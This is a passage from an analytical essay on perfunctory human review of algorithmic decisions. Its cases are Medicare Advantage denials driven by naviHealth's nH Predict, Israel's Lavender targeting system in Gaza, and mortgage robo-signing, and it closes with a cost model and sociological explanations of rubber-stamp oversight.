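where *A* is the share of denials that patients or their doctors appeal and *R* is the share of those appeals that succeed. In the inspector general's data for nursing home admissions, *A* was 18% and *R* was 95%, so appeals reversed about 17% of all denials. Out of 1,000 denials, 180 led to an appeal and 171 of those succeeded. Nobody tested the other 820.

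The same formula gives the share of *wrongful* denials that appeals correct, but only if both rates are measured among wrongful denials. Those rates are unpublished because nobody knows how many of the 820 were wrong. The table shows how that share changes with the number of wrongful denials among them, counting every successful appeal as a wrongful denial.

| Share of the 820 that were wrong | Wrongful denials in total | Share corrected on appeal |
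|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 171 | 100% |
| 25% | 376 | 45% |
| 50% | 581 | 29% |
| 95% | 950 | 18% |

An appeal system could thus have a 95% reversal rate whether it corrects every mistaken denial or misses four out of five. The first is hard to believe, since patients would have to know almost perfectly which denials are wrong. HHS OIG said only that the high rate raised concerns about denials nobody had appealed.

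The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that more than 90% of appealed denials based on nH Predict are reversed. Ars Technica's *UnitedHealth uses AI model with 90% error rate to deny care* (2023) presents this as an error rate in its headline. But appealed denials are probably the most doubtful ones, so the error rate for all denials could be much lower. A reversal also doesn't show how far the software's prediction was from the patient's actual recovery time.

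Insurers may also concede appeals for reasons unrelated to the patient. KFF notes that if an insurer upholds its refusal of an admission, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals might prefer to concede nearly all of them. The high reversal rate would then be weaker evidence of medical error, but the insurer would also be refusing care when it was unwilling to defend the refusal.

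The plaintiffs also claim that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal, The Hospitalist reports. The same figure has been published for a different insurance market, and the people suing Cigna use it for refused claims in general. It is far too low for admissions in Medicare Advantage, where patients appealed 18% of nursing home denials, 31% of rehabilitation hospital denials and 36% of long-term care hospital denials. If 90% of appealed denials were reversed, an appeal rate of 0.2% would correct fewer than 2 denials in 1,000, compared with 171 in the inspector general's data.

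The lawsuit, however, is mainly about patients who were already in a nursing home when payment stopped. There is no public figure for how often patients appeal notices that payment is ending, but 0.2% is implausible there too. Medicare's contractors received about 227,000 fast appeals in 2022 from patients whose Medicare Advantage plans were ending payment for rehabilitation. If only 0.2% of notices led to an appeal, insurers would have sent more than 113 million notices that year, when Medicare Advantage had roughly 30 million members. In July 2026 two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked UnitedHealthcare how many notices it had issued since 2023, how many patients appealed and how many won.

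A patient who wins an appeal against a discharge date, unlike one who wins an appeal for admission, may be given another date within days. A former case manager told STAT that her supervisor had her request updated records immediately after a patient won, and that another denial nearly always followed. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022 and lost the third. He went home with a fever and returned to hospital the next day, where he was diagnosed with bacterial meningitis.

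A high success rate on appeal is less reassuring when a patient receives repeated notices. If she appeals every notice and has a 90% chance each time, she has a 73% chance of winning three in a row and a 48% chance of winning seven. naviHealth says it may issue another denial because an obstacle to going home has been removed, for instance by installing a wheelchair ramp, or because it disagrees with the contractor that heard the appeal.

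Case managers with a 1% target were also better off if their patients didn't appeal. Appeals typically added several days to a stay, and three extra days on a 17-day prediction put it 18% over. Lynch said her supervisor told her that her appeals were too high and asked whether she was finding out why patients filed them. naviHealth said it asked about the reasons so it could improve its service.

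### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall in May 2022. According to the complaint, UnitedHealthcare paid for 19 days of therapy and then stopped, although his doctors described his muscles as "paralyzed and weak". His family lost an appeal and spent about $150,000 on his care before he died in July 2023. That November, his estate and the estate of Dale Tetzloff, a stroke patient, brought a proposed class action against UnitedHealth and naviHealth in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota. Seven more plaintiffs had joined by the time the court issued its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025).

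In that ruling, on 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim let two claims continue, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied duty of good faith, which requires each side to deal fairly under the contract. *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, by the law firm AGG, lists the plaintiffs' other claims as unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith, negligence and unfair business practices under state laws. Those claims did not go forward.

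The federal Medicare Act, which overrides many state laws on the same subject, determined which claims could proceed. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) explains that most of the claims would have required the court to apply Medicare's own standards, whereas the contract claims depended on UnitedHealthcare's documents. In those documents, UnitedHealthcare told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The judge also excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's long appeal process before suing, according to DLA Piper's *Lawsuit over AI usage by Medicare Advantage plans allowed to proceed* (2025).

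The surviving case is therefore more about who made the decisions than whether they were medically correct. Tunheim refused UnitedHealth's request for permission to seek reconsideration, but confirmed that the plaintiffs can sue only over breaches of the terms in those coverage documents. A doctor's signature on every denial may help the company, although the judge in the Cigna case would not accept a doctor who merely "pushes the button".

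In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked the court to split discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. It wanted to first examine whether naviHealth had used nH Predict in place of medical directors for the named plaintiffs, and then ask for judgment on that question alone. The company might then have won without disclosing much about how it treated other patients. The court refused because the facts about the plaintiffs were too closely connected to those about other patients.

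The two sides went on arguing about what UnitedHealth had to produce. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), dated 9 March, gave the plaintiffs much of what they wanted:

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | The court refused |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | How it works, its goals, its developers, and whether they meant it to replace doctors' decisions | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
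| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Disciplinary records for all naviHealth employees |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to manage post-acute care, and expected savings | The companies' general value, revenue and profits |
| Oversight | Records of government investigations and of UnitedHealth's internal AI Review Board | Internal investigations of other algorithms |

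The staff records could show whether managers applied the 1% target to individuals and punished those who missed it. Without the data and code, the plaintiffs will find it harder to test the predictions' accuracy, but they may not need to, because a company can break a promise that doctors will decide even if its software predicts well. The court deferred the question of whether naviHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

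The plaintiffs also base damages on the value of human review. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed on 17 August, they argue that members paid premiums for a promised review process and received something worth less. On that theory, a member might be owed money without proving that her own stay ended too early. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly prevents customers from challenging prices that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs say the company raised this defence more than a year after the deadline.

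The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, and UnitedHealth has until 4 March 2027 to oppose the request. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) set an approximate trial-ready date of 6 December 2027.

Patients have brought a similar proposed class action against Humana, which also uses naviHealth. The plaintiffs include the family of Susan Hagood. In late 2022, when she was 80, Humana refused her a place in a long-term care hospital and agreed to pay for a nursing home instead. She developed sepsis there, and her son told STAT that Humana stopped paying after two weeks. Humana says it uses "augmented intelligence" to speed up approvals and that only medical directors issue denials.

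## Approval of machine-generated targets in Gaza

Like UnitedHealth and Humana, the Israeli military says that software only assists its staff and that people make the final decisions, which in this case were about whom to kill. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reports the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to choose targets in Gaza. They said that the system marked tens of thousands of people as suspected militants, and that the human check was so slight that one officer called himself "a stamp of approval".

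All six officers had served in the war and spoke anonymously. The investigation appeared on 3 April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call. *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) is a parallel report in the Guardian, but it adds little independent support because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024).

### From score to strike

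According to the officers, in earlier wars the military bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Staff had to gather evidence of each man's rank, find out where he lived and establish when he was there, which they could do for a few dozen people. On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel and abducted 240. The military then decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target for assassination, regardless of rank. There were tens of thousands of members, and Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ones.

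Lavender, which supplied the names, used surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on data about known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, described how to build a similar machine. His examples of suspicious signs included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

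The military set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held 37,000 people, about 1.6% of the population. After an officer had checked a name, tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", followed the person and alerted the military when he entered his family home. Other software estimated how many civilians were in the house. If the estimate was within the permitted limit, the air force could bomb the house.

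Three officers said that the military used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save more expensive bombs. One said that this ruled out strikes on junior targets in high-rise buildings, but that in a building with only a few floors, the military could kill the target and everyone else inside.

Another system, the Gospel, marks buildings instead of people. The military said the system helped find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

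### The 20-second check

At first, Lavender only assisted human analysts. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the software was right about 90% of them. The officers said that from then on they were to treat its output almost as an order, without having to find out why it had picked someone or look at the underlying intelligence.

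Officers still had to confirm that the target was male. The armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so the military assumed that any woman on the list was there by mistake. Abraham attributes this rule to several officers, but only one of them mentioned spending 20 seconds on each target. He was a senior officer, called B. in the article, describing his own practice: "I would invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage". He said it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one. A later article in +972 Magazine attributes the 20 seconds to officers in general, which goes further than the original report.

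B. also said that he did "dozens" of these checks a day. At 20 seconds each, 60 checks would take 20 minutes, while an eight-hour day would allow eight minutes for each. B. may have had a lot of other work, and he said that the short check saved time. But his caseload alone, unlike that of Cigna's busiest doctors, doesn't explain such a short check. The military had reduced it to a single question that an officer could answer in 20 seconds.

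For the whole list, checks of that length would take

$$37{,}000 \times 20 \text{ seconds} = 740{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 206 \text{ hours}$$

The table compares this with longer checks, assuming 20 officers each spend 12 hours a day on checks. The team size is invented.

| Time per person | Total hours | Days for 20 officers |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 0.9 |
| 10 minutes | 6,200 | 26 |
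| 1 hour | 37,000 | 154 |

The military probably had time to spend ten minutes on each name, since 100 officers could have checked the whole list of 37,000 people in about five days. It could not have investigated each person as it used to investigate a few dozen commanders, at least not within weeks. One officer defended the short check, saying that verifying a senior commander was worth an officer's time but verifying a junior militant was not. He said he accepted that the software would sometimes lead them to kill the wrong person.

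The officers disagreed about how long the practice lasted. One, called E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Yet the military reportedly approved automatic use of Lavender's list about two weeks into the war, and another source said the military began tracking everyone on the list a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is right, officers may have used the 20-second check for only a short time. The sources said that by April 2024 the military had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes.

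### What the check could catch

If 10% of a list of 37,000 is wrong, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking their sex can remove only the women among them. Abraham does not report how many were women, so the table shows results for three possible numbers, on the assumption that officers always identified sex correctly by voice.

| Women among the 3,700 | People removed | Wrongly marked men who remain | Share of the remaining list |
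|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 370 | 3,330 | 9.1% |
| 25% | 925 | 2,775 | 7.7% |
| 50% | 1,850 | 1,850 | 5.3% |

The first row may be the most realistic. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, an older brother or some other man. The software also mistook militants' relatives, police and civil defence workers with similar communication patterns, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname for militants.

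An officer who approved every male target would catch none of the men Lavender had wrongly marked. More time to confirm that each target was male would not have helped. To catch these errors, he would have had to examine evidence on a different question, such as whether the man now using the phone was the man Lavender had scored. The officers said the military had told them not to bother checking, so automation bias alone does not explain the approvals.

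The figure of 3,700 is rough. If the sample had 300 names, a result of 90% accuracy is compatible with a true error rate of about 7% to 13%, or about 2,400 to 5,000 people. The check covered whether Lavender had correctly linked a person to Hamas, so it may have missed phones that later changed hands.

The error rate would also rise as the threshold was lowered, because people with lower scores are less likely to be militants. Suppose a strict threshold gives 20,000 names, 5% of them wrong, and a looser one adds 17,000 more, 25% of them wrong. The error rate for the whole list rises from 5% to about 14%. Abraham does not report which threshold the military used for its sample, so the 10% may not apply to the list at its longest.

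It was unclear even what counted as a wrong identification. One source asked whether a man counts as a Hamas operative if he helps the group without being on its payroll, or if he left it years ago. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He thought this made the software more likely to select civilians.

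The number of people who died because of Lavender's errors could be lower or higher than 3,700, since the list is not a count of strikes or deaths. Many people on the list may never have been attacked. OPB reported in mid-December 2023 that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets of all kinds, so by then it can't have carried out a separate strike on each of the 37,000 people. But a strike on one wrongly marked man at home could also kill his family.

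### "Bring us more targets"

B. said that superiors constantly pressed his unit for more targets and "really shouted at us". On days when nobody on the list scored high enough for a strike, the officers attacked people with lower scores. At times the military defined a Hamas operative so broadly that the software began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

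Pressure reportedly also came from the prime minister. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an account in the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. Halevi replied that the military did not have that many approved targets. Netanyahu is said to have answered, "I don't care about targets," and then told him to bring down buildings.

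This demand differs from a time quota at an insurer in two ways. First, patients and their doctors determine how many claims reach Cigna, so a doctor there could improve her score only by working faster. Israeli officers could also create more cases by lowering the threshold, much as EviCore could turn its "dial". Second, Cigna's dashboard credited a doctor for every decision, whether approval or refusal. Israeli commanders wanted approved targets, so an officer who rejected a name had used time without producing one.

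Abraham reports no individual productivity score, bonus or fixed number of approvals per officer. The pressure he describes was informal and depended on how quickly the air force used up its targets. One officer said that if a strike fell through, they moved on to the next name: "You have another 36,000 waiting."

### The estimate of civilian deaths

Confirming that the target was male did not by itself authorise a strike. B. said permission to bomb was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage", the military's term for expected harm to civilians and their property. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* emphasises this second check in its criticism of Abraham's later work. It quotes Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert, as saying AI can help reduce such harm, for instance by showing that a bomb from another direction would send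 its blast towards open ground.

According to the officers, the second check was also mostly automatic. Software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had supposedly left. If half had left, it counted five people in a house that had held ten. To save time, nobody watched the house to see how many people were there.

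This method can badly undercount the people in a house even if the military correctly estimates how much of the neighbourhood has evacuated. Suppose half the families have left, each as a whole. A house registered to ten people now holds either ten or none, but the military would estimate five. Because it waited until the target was at home, it would tend to bomb the houses that were still full. Displaced relatives staying there could raise the number above ten. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding inside.

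The estimate also assumed that Lavender had identified the target correctly. If the software had marked a civilian by mistake, the calculation counted the people around him but treated him as the militant. A careful count of the household could reduce the number of deaths but could not correct that mistake.

The officers said the military set a fixed limit on civilian deaths for strikes on all junior militants instead of weighing each case. One gave the limit as 15 civilians for each militant, another as 20. American forces fighting Islamic State in Iraq and Syria reportedly had a much stricter rule. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in that campaign, said in 2021 that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero. A strike expected to kill 15 civilians required special permission from the head of US Central Command. A request that has to go to a senior general gives more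 people a chance to object than a standing limit does, though this does not show how long American officers spent on each target.

The information could also be out of date by the time of the strike. One source described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. and had moved his family elsewhere by the time the air force struck at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building. Three sources said they had witnessed a strike on a family's home when the intended target was not inside.

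After strikes in earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls to find out who had died. The sources said the military dropped this step for junior targets to save time. Officers therefore did not learn whether they had killed the target or whether he had been a militant, so they could not use strike results to correct the 90% figure.

### The military's reply

Israel's military, the IDF, published its reply to the Guardian on its website, and The Washington Times (2024) reported it on 3 April, the day the investigation appeared. The IDF denied using an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It said the system in question was "simply a database" for cross-checking intelligence sources to produce up-to-date information on members of armed groups, and was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military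 could attack.

The military replied that analysts must examine each target independently to verify that it meets the definitions in international law and further restrictions in the military's own directives. It said that commanders must also assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike, and that they do not go ahead if the harm would be excessive. It said that most of the munitions it used were precision-guided, and that its aircraft calculate an exact release point for the others. It denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It also said that Hamas places its fighters and equipment among civilians, and the officers partly agreed.

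In a separate statement to +972 and Local Call, a spokesperson called the software "auxiliary tools" for officers and denied that a kill list existed. On 7 April another spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets, according to UPI (2024).

Much of the reply sets out what the military's rules require, while the officers describe what they did. Both could be accurate if officers treated a check of the target's sex as the required examination. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analysis on the international law blog Opinio Juris, also finds the two accounts partly consistent. Software that gathers data has not analysed it, so it matters whether anyone analyses it before a name goes to the team that plans the strike.

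The military's denial that any system predicts who is a militant is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, "Col. Yoav", the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people still make the decisions. Cross-checking sources would not require a threshold. The military may have been distinguishing between predicting that someone is a militant and ranking people for an analyst to examine, or the colonel may have been describing a different system. He said the military first used his tool in May 2021, whereas Abraham's sources said that Lavender was developed to create targets in the current war.

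The military could help settle the matter by publishing how many names analysts rejected and how long they spent on each. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI written about nine months into the war, notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the military's systems. It still concludes that the evidence points to AI being used more for speed than for accuracy.

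### Later evidence

Human Rights Watch (2024) examined Lavender, the Gospel and other Israeli tools that September. Its sources included personal details of Gaza residents and other data that the Israeli military had apparently published online by mistake. It found that the tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. This supports the officers' complaints about the software's inputs but provides little evidence of how long reviews took.

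The largest new body of testimony is in *NAZA*, a documentary that premiered in Venice in September 2026 and is named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, say they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. According to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026), the soldiers describe AI systems that identified low-ranking Hamas suspects, the use of hacked phones to locate them, and night strikes on their homes.

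The film's 24 witnesses are not an independent test of the 2024 report, which relied on six. Abraham co-directed the film, and he and Szor had already published some of the testimony in earlier articles. The 24 may well include some of the original six. B.'s figure of 20 seconds therefore still depends on his own account and Abraham's reporting of it.

The film's critics question how much its witnesses could know. In *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, Zlochin (2026) doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. In *NAZA's allegation of a system*, Grobman (2026) argues that the film mistakes one part of the targeting process for the whole. On his account, intelligence and civilian-harm estimates informed the decision to strike, but other people made it.

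The same objection could apply to B., who checked names at one stage of a longer process. If somebody later examined the evidence against each man, the 20-second check was a preliminary screen and much less alarming. But the later stages the officers described dealt with where the man was, which bomb to use and how many civilians might die, and would not have caught a mistake about who he was. The military says its analysts make an independent examination, so the two sides disagree about whether that examination took place.

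In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Ben Daniel objects more broadly to approving targets one by one. He argues that each strike can look defensible on its own while nobody assesses the total number of deaths from thousands of such approvals.

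### Software and policy

Several experts told +972 Magazine that human decisions explain the destruction better than the software does. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, said the technology was a problem but that "human decisions" determined how the military used it. Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, argued that AI gives armies a justification for violence they already wanted to commit.

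The officers' accounts support much of this. The military, not Lavender, decided that every junior member of Hamas was worth killing at home, that killing 15 or 20 civilians with him was acceptable, and that confirming his sex was enough of a check. It could have used the same scores to choose people to investigate fully.

B. also said that after about the first week, the permitted number of civilian deaths fell from 15 to five. This made it "really difficult for us to attack", he said, because they could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. The military later raised the limit again. How easily officers could attack changed because of a rule that commanders set, not because of the software's scores.

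Lavender's list can't explain the initial pace of bombing if its automatic use began about two weeks into the war. By Halevi's reported figure, the air force struck about 750 targets a day in the first two days. The military said it had struck 15,000 by 10 November, which works out at about 410 a day for the 33 days after those first two.

Machine-generated targets may help explain how the military sustained its bombing. Halevi had told Netanyahu that he was short of approved targets, and the 2021 book had proposed AI as the remedy for this "human bottleneck". Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders intended mass killing from the start but could not have carried it out on this scale without AI. That is difficult to test, since the government could also have ordered bombing without individual targets, as Netanyahu reportedly suggested. It is easier to accept the more limited claim that software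 removed a practical constraint on how many people the military could mark as targets.

B. defended the software as less emotional than people, saying he trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A grieving analyst could make worse decisions than a program. But people working in the same atmosphere chose Lavender's threshold and how many civilian deaths to allow, so the software did not keep their anger out of the process.

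Some officers knew far more about the people in a house than B. learned in his 20 seconds. Abraham and Szor describe one who, in hundreds of cases, was aware of a family's ordinary life before a strike, such as a man talking to his wife, a television, a prayer or a crying baby. He cleared the bombings anyway and, when asked why, said, "You understand that the objective is to destroy."

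## Why organisations keep a sign-off that checks little

Cigna, naviHealth and the Israeli military all kept a step in which a person approved each decision, although insiders said this person often checked very little. Dropping the step would have saved some time, and doing it properly would have taken much more. A simple cost model shows why an organisation might do neither.

### The cheapest review

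Suppose an organisation chooses how many minutes, *t*, a reviewer spends on each case. Its expected cost per case is

$$C(t) = wt + qL\,(1 - D(t))$$

where *w* is the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time, *q* is the share of proposals that are wrong, *D(t)* is the detection rate after *t* minutes, and *L* is what a missed error costs the organisation. If nobody signs, the organisation also pays a penalty, *P*.

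The penalty disappears once somebody signs, whether they spent ten minutes on the file or one second. The penalty therefore gives the organisation a reason to get a signature, but only *L* gives it a reason to make the review longer.

Take a review that costs $10, which buys about four minutes of a medical director's time, and catches 80% of errors. If 10% of proposals are wrong, 100 reviews cost $1,000 and catch eight errors, so the review pays only if

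$$L > \frac{\$10}{0.10 \times 0.80} = \$125$$

The table compares the expected cost per case of three choices. The $100 penalty for a missing signature is an invented figure, and the few cents that an instant signature costs are left out.

| Cost of a missed error to the organisation | No signature | Signature without review | $10 review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $50 | $105 | $5 | $11 |
| $125 | $112.50 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
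| $500 | $150 | $50 | $20 |

When a missed error costs the organisation $50, signing without looking is the cheapest choice. More accurate software makes this more likely to be the case. If only 1% of proposals are wrong, the same review saves money only when a missed error costs more than $1,250.

The organisation could also pay for a review that takes longer than an instant signature but less than four minutes, but a very short one may end before the reviewer has worked out where to look in the file. The cheapest choice is therefore either a review long enough to find errors or the fastest possible signature, and a small fall in *L* can move an organisation from one to the other.

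*L* counts only the organisation's own losses. Gene Lokken's family spent about $150,000 on his care after UnitedHealthcare stopped paying, but that money becomes a cost to the company only if a court makes it pay. At an insurer, *L* can even be negative, because a wrongful refusal that nobody challenges leaves the insurer with money it should have paid out. If *B* is the bill, *K* is what an appeal costs the insurer to handle, and patients appeal a share *A* of wrongful refusals and always win, then

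$$L = AK - (1 - A)B$$

Cigna estimated a saving of about $135 for each refused nerve test and an appeal rate of 5%. With those figures, an appeal would have to cost about $2,600 before the average wrongful refusal lost the insurer money, and about $5,100 before a $10 review paid for itself. Cigna says the savings go to its clients. If so, *B* drops out of the formula, but an appeal would still have to cost $2,500 to justify the review. The formula omits customers who leave and doctors who resubmit their bills. There is no evidence that anyone at Cigna made this calculation.

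Managers may not know enough to compare the cost of careful review with the cost of missed errors. They see reviewers' wages every month, but they see missed errors only if somebody looks for them, and if nobody does, they may act as if those errors cost nothing.

### Foreclosure affidavits

American mortgage companies provide a precedent that involved no AI. In 23 states, a lender usually must go to court to take the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. The mortgage servicer, which collects payments for the lender, files an affidavit, a sworn statement of facts such as the amount owed. Judges often rely on it without hearing a witness. In 2010 it emerged that a few employees were signing these documents in huge numbers. The Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* describes this practice,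 known as robo-signing.

The best-known signer was Jeffrey Stephan, who led a small team at GMAC Mortgage in Pennsylvania. He estimated in the Palm Beach County Circuit Court's *Deposition of Jeffrey Stephan* (2009) that his team brought him 10,000 documents a month. Six months later, in the Maine District Court's *Deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he put the number at 6,000 to 8,000, or about 400 a day. Outside law firms drafted the documents, and his staff printed them, filled in the blanks and stamped his name without checking the facts.

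In the Maine case, Stephan had sworn that he had custody and control of the loan records and that a true copy of the borrower's promissory note was attached. He testified that when he signed such affidavits he looked at the figures, the borrower's name and whether he had authority to sign. He did not check that the attachments were there or know whether anything else in the affidavit was true. He also did not sign in front of the notary who certified his signature.

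Stephan said he compared the figures with GMAC's computer records every time, and that an affidavit of this kind took him five to ten minutes. At five minutes each, 400 documents would take 33 hours, while an eight-hour day allows an average of 72 seconds each. So he can't have spent five minutes on every document. But the 400 included deeds and mortgage transfers, which he may have signed in seconds, leaving more time for the affidavits.

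GMAC did not tie Stephan's pay to volume, and he understood that he was following company policy. Bulk signing therefore does not require a bonus, and giving one person 400 documents a day may be enough to produce it.

Other companies did much the same. Beth Ann Cottrell, a manager at Chase, said in her deposition that she and her fellow managers signed about 18,000 documents a month. According to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*, she did not have personal knowledge of their contents but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge".

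In September 2010 GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states, and three other large servicers soon halted foreclosure sales. GMAC called the problem a procedural error and said it believed the affidavits were factually accurate, according to National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer*.

Bank regulators partly confirmed this. The Federal Reserve and three other agencies examined about 2,800 files at 14 servicers and reported in April 2011 that the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments and that only a small number of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead. In some of those, the borrower had protection as a member of the armed forces or had an approved trial plan for new loan terms. When an affidavit gave the wrong amount, the error was typically less than $500, and nearly half of these errors went against the borrower. However, the examiners had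 not checked full payment histories and said they could not reliably estimate how many foreclosures were wrong.

In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states, made up of $20 billion in relief for borrowers and $5 billion in cash (HUD, *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement*, 2012). The total can't be attributed to robo-signing alone, because the settlement also covered deceptive offers to modify loans, improper documents in bankruptcy cases and a separate investigation of Bank of America's lending.

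Even a small part of the settlement would have paid for a lot of reading. About 2.4 million loans were in foreclosure at the end of 2010, and the five companies handled 60% of the market, so they probably had about 1.4 million of those loans. If robo-signing accounted for only 1% of the settlement, that would be roughly $170 a loan, or somewhat less after counting foreclosures from other years. The servicers' choice may have saved money each month but cost them more in the end, though a company that did not expect anyone to find out would still have made it.

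### Legitimacy and blame

A signature can also be valuable because of how it looks to outsiders. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many formal procedures because society expects them, whether or not they help with the work. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy and resources and is more likely to survive. But the procedure may fit the daily work badly, so the organisation lets the work depart from it and relaxes internal controls, since close inspection would expose the gap. Sociologists call this decoupling. On this account, an insurer employs medical directors partly because patients, employers and courts expect a doctor to make medical decisions, and a doctor's name on the letter meets that expectation.

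If Meyer and Rowan are right, organisations with a nominal sign-off are likely to avoid checking how well it works. The mortgage servicers fit this well, because the Federal Reserve found weak quality control and internal auditing at all 14. The Israeli military reportedly stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior targets, though the officers said this was to save time. The insurers fit less well. Cigna counted each doctor's decisions, and naviHealth tracked how closely patients' stays matched its predictions, so managers at both companies closely monitored their staff's output. Far less is known about whether they monitored accuracy.

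Cases where no rule requires a signature better show whether organisations keep one to look legitimate or to avoid a penalty. Cigna says it largely based PXDX on Medicare's automatic refusals, which involve no doctor. Cigna's own refusals rest on medical necessity, for which many states require a doctor, and a doctor signs them. This suggests that the legal requirement matters more than the appearance of legitimacy, but it is only one comparison, and a public programme may need less help than a private insurer to look legitimate.

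A human sign-off also gives an organisation someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied high-profile accidents in complex automated systems and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary of her idea by EPIC, a community of ethnographers, the human operator nearest to an automated system may absorb the moral and legal responsibility and so protect the technology. This can happen by accident or by design.

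Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit that closely fits this idea. Police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the people who had handled the investigation, and the chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

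Elish's idea fits the bulk cases much less well. Patients sued Cigna, UnitedHealth and naviHealth, not the doctors who had signed the refusals. The servicers paid for the mortgage settlement, although Ohio's attorney general sued one GMAC employee along with the company. The Israeli military disputed the officers' account of the process instead of blaming them for the approvals. It is probably easier to blame an operator for one bad decision than for thousands. When a doctor has signed 121,000 refusals in two months, people ask who gave her that many. An organisation could still keep the signature in the hope of shifting blame, even if this rarely works.

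Green argues that a law restricting "solely" automated decisions gives organisations a reason to add a rubber stamp, because on a literal reading any human involvement takes a decision outside the law. He argues that stricter oversight rules also do harm, because they reassure lawmakers and the public that a flawed tool is safe to use. His main example is the Wisconsin ruling that let judges consult risk scores at sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court was worried about errors and bias in the scores, but it upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. However, a score is only useful if it can change some sentences, and the court's worries apply whenever it can.

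Human oversight also lets an organisation praise its software while playing down the software's influence on decisions. Green cites Austria's employment service, which promotes its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but calls it a mere "second opinion" when critics point to its limits.

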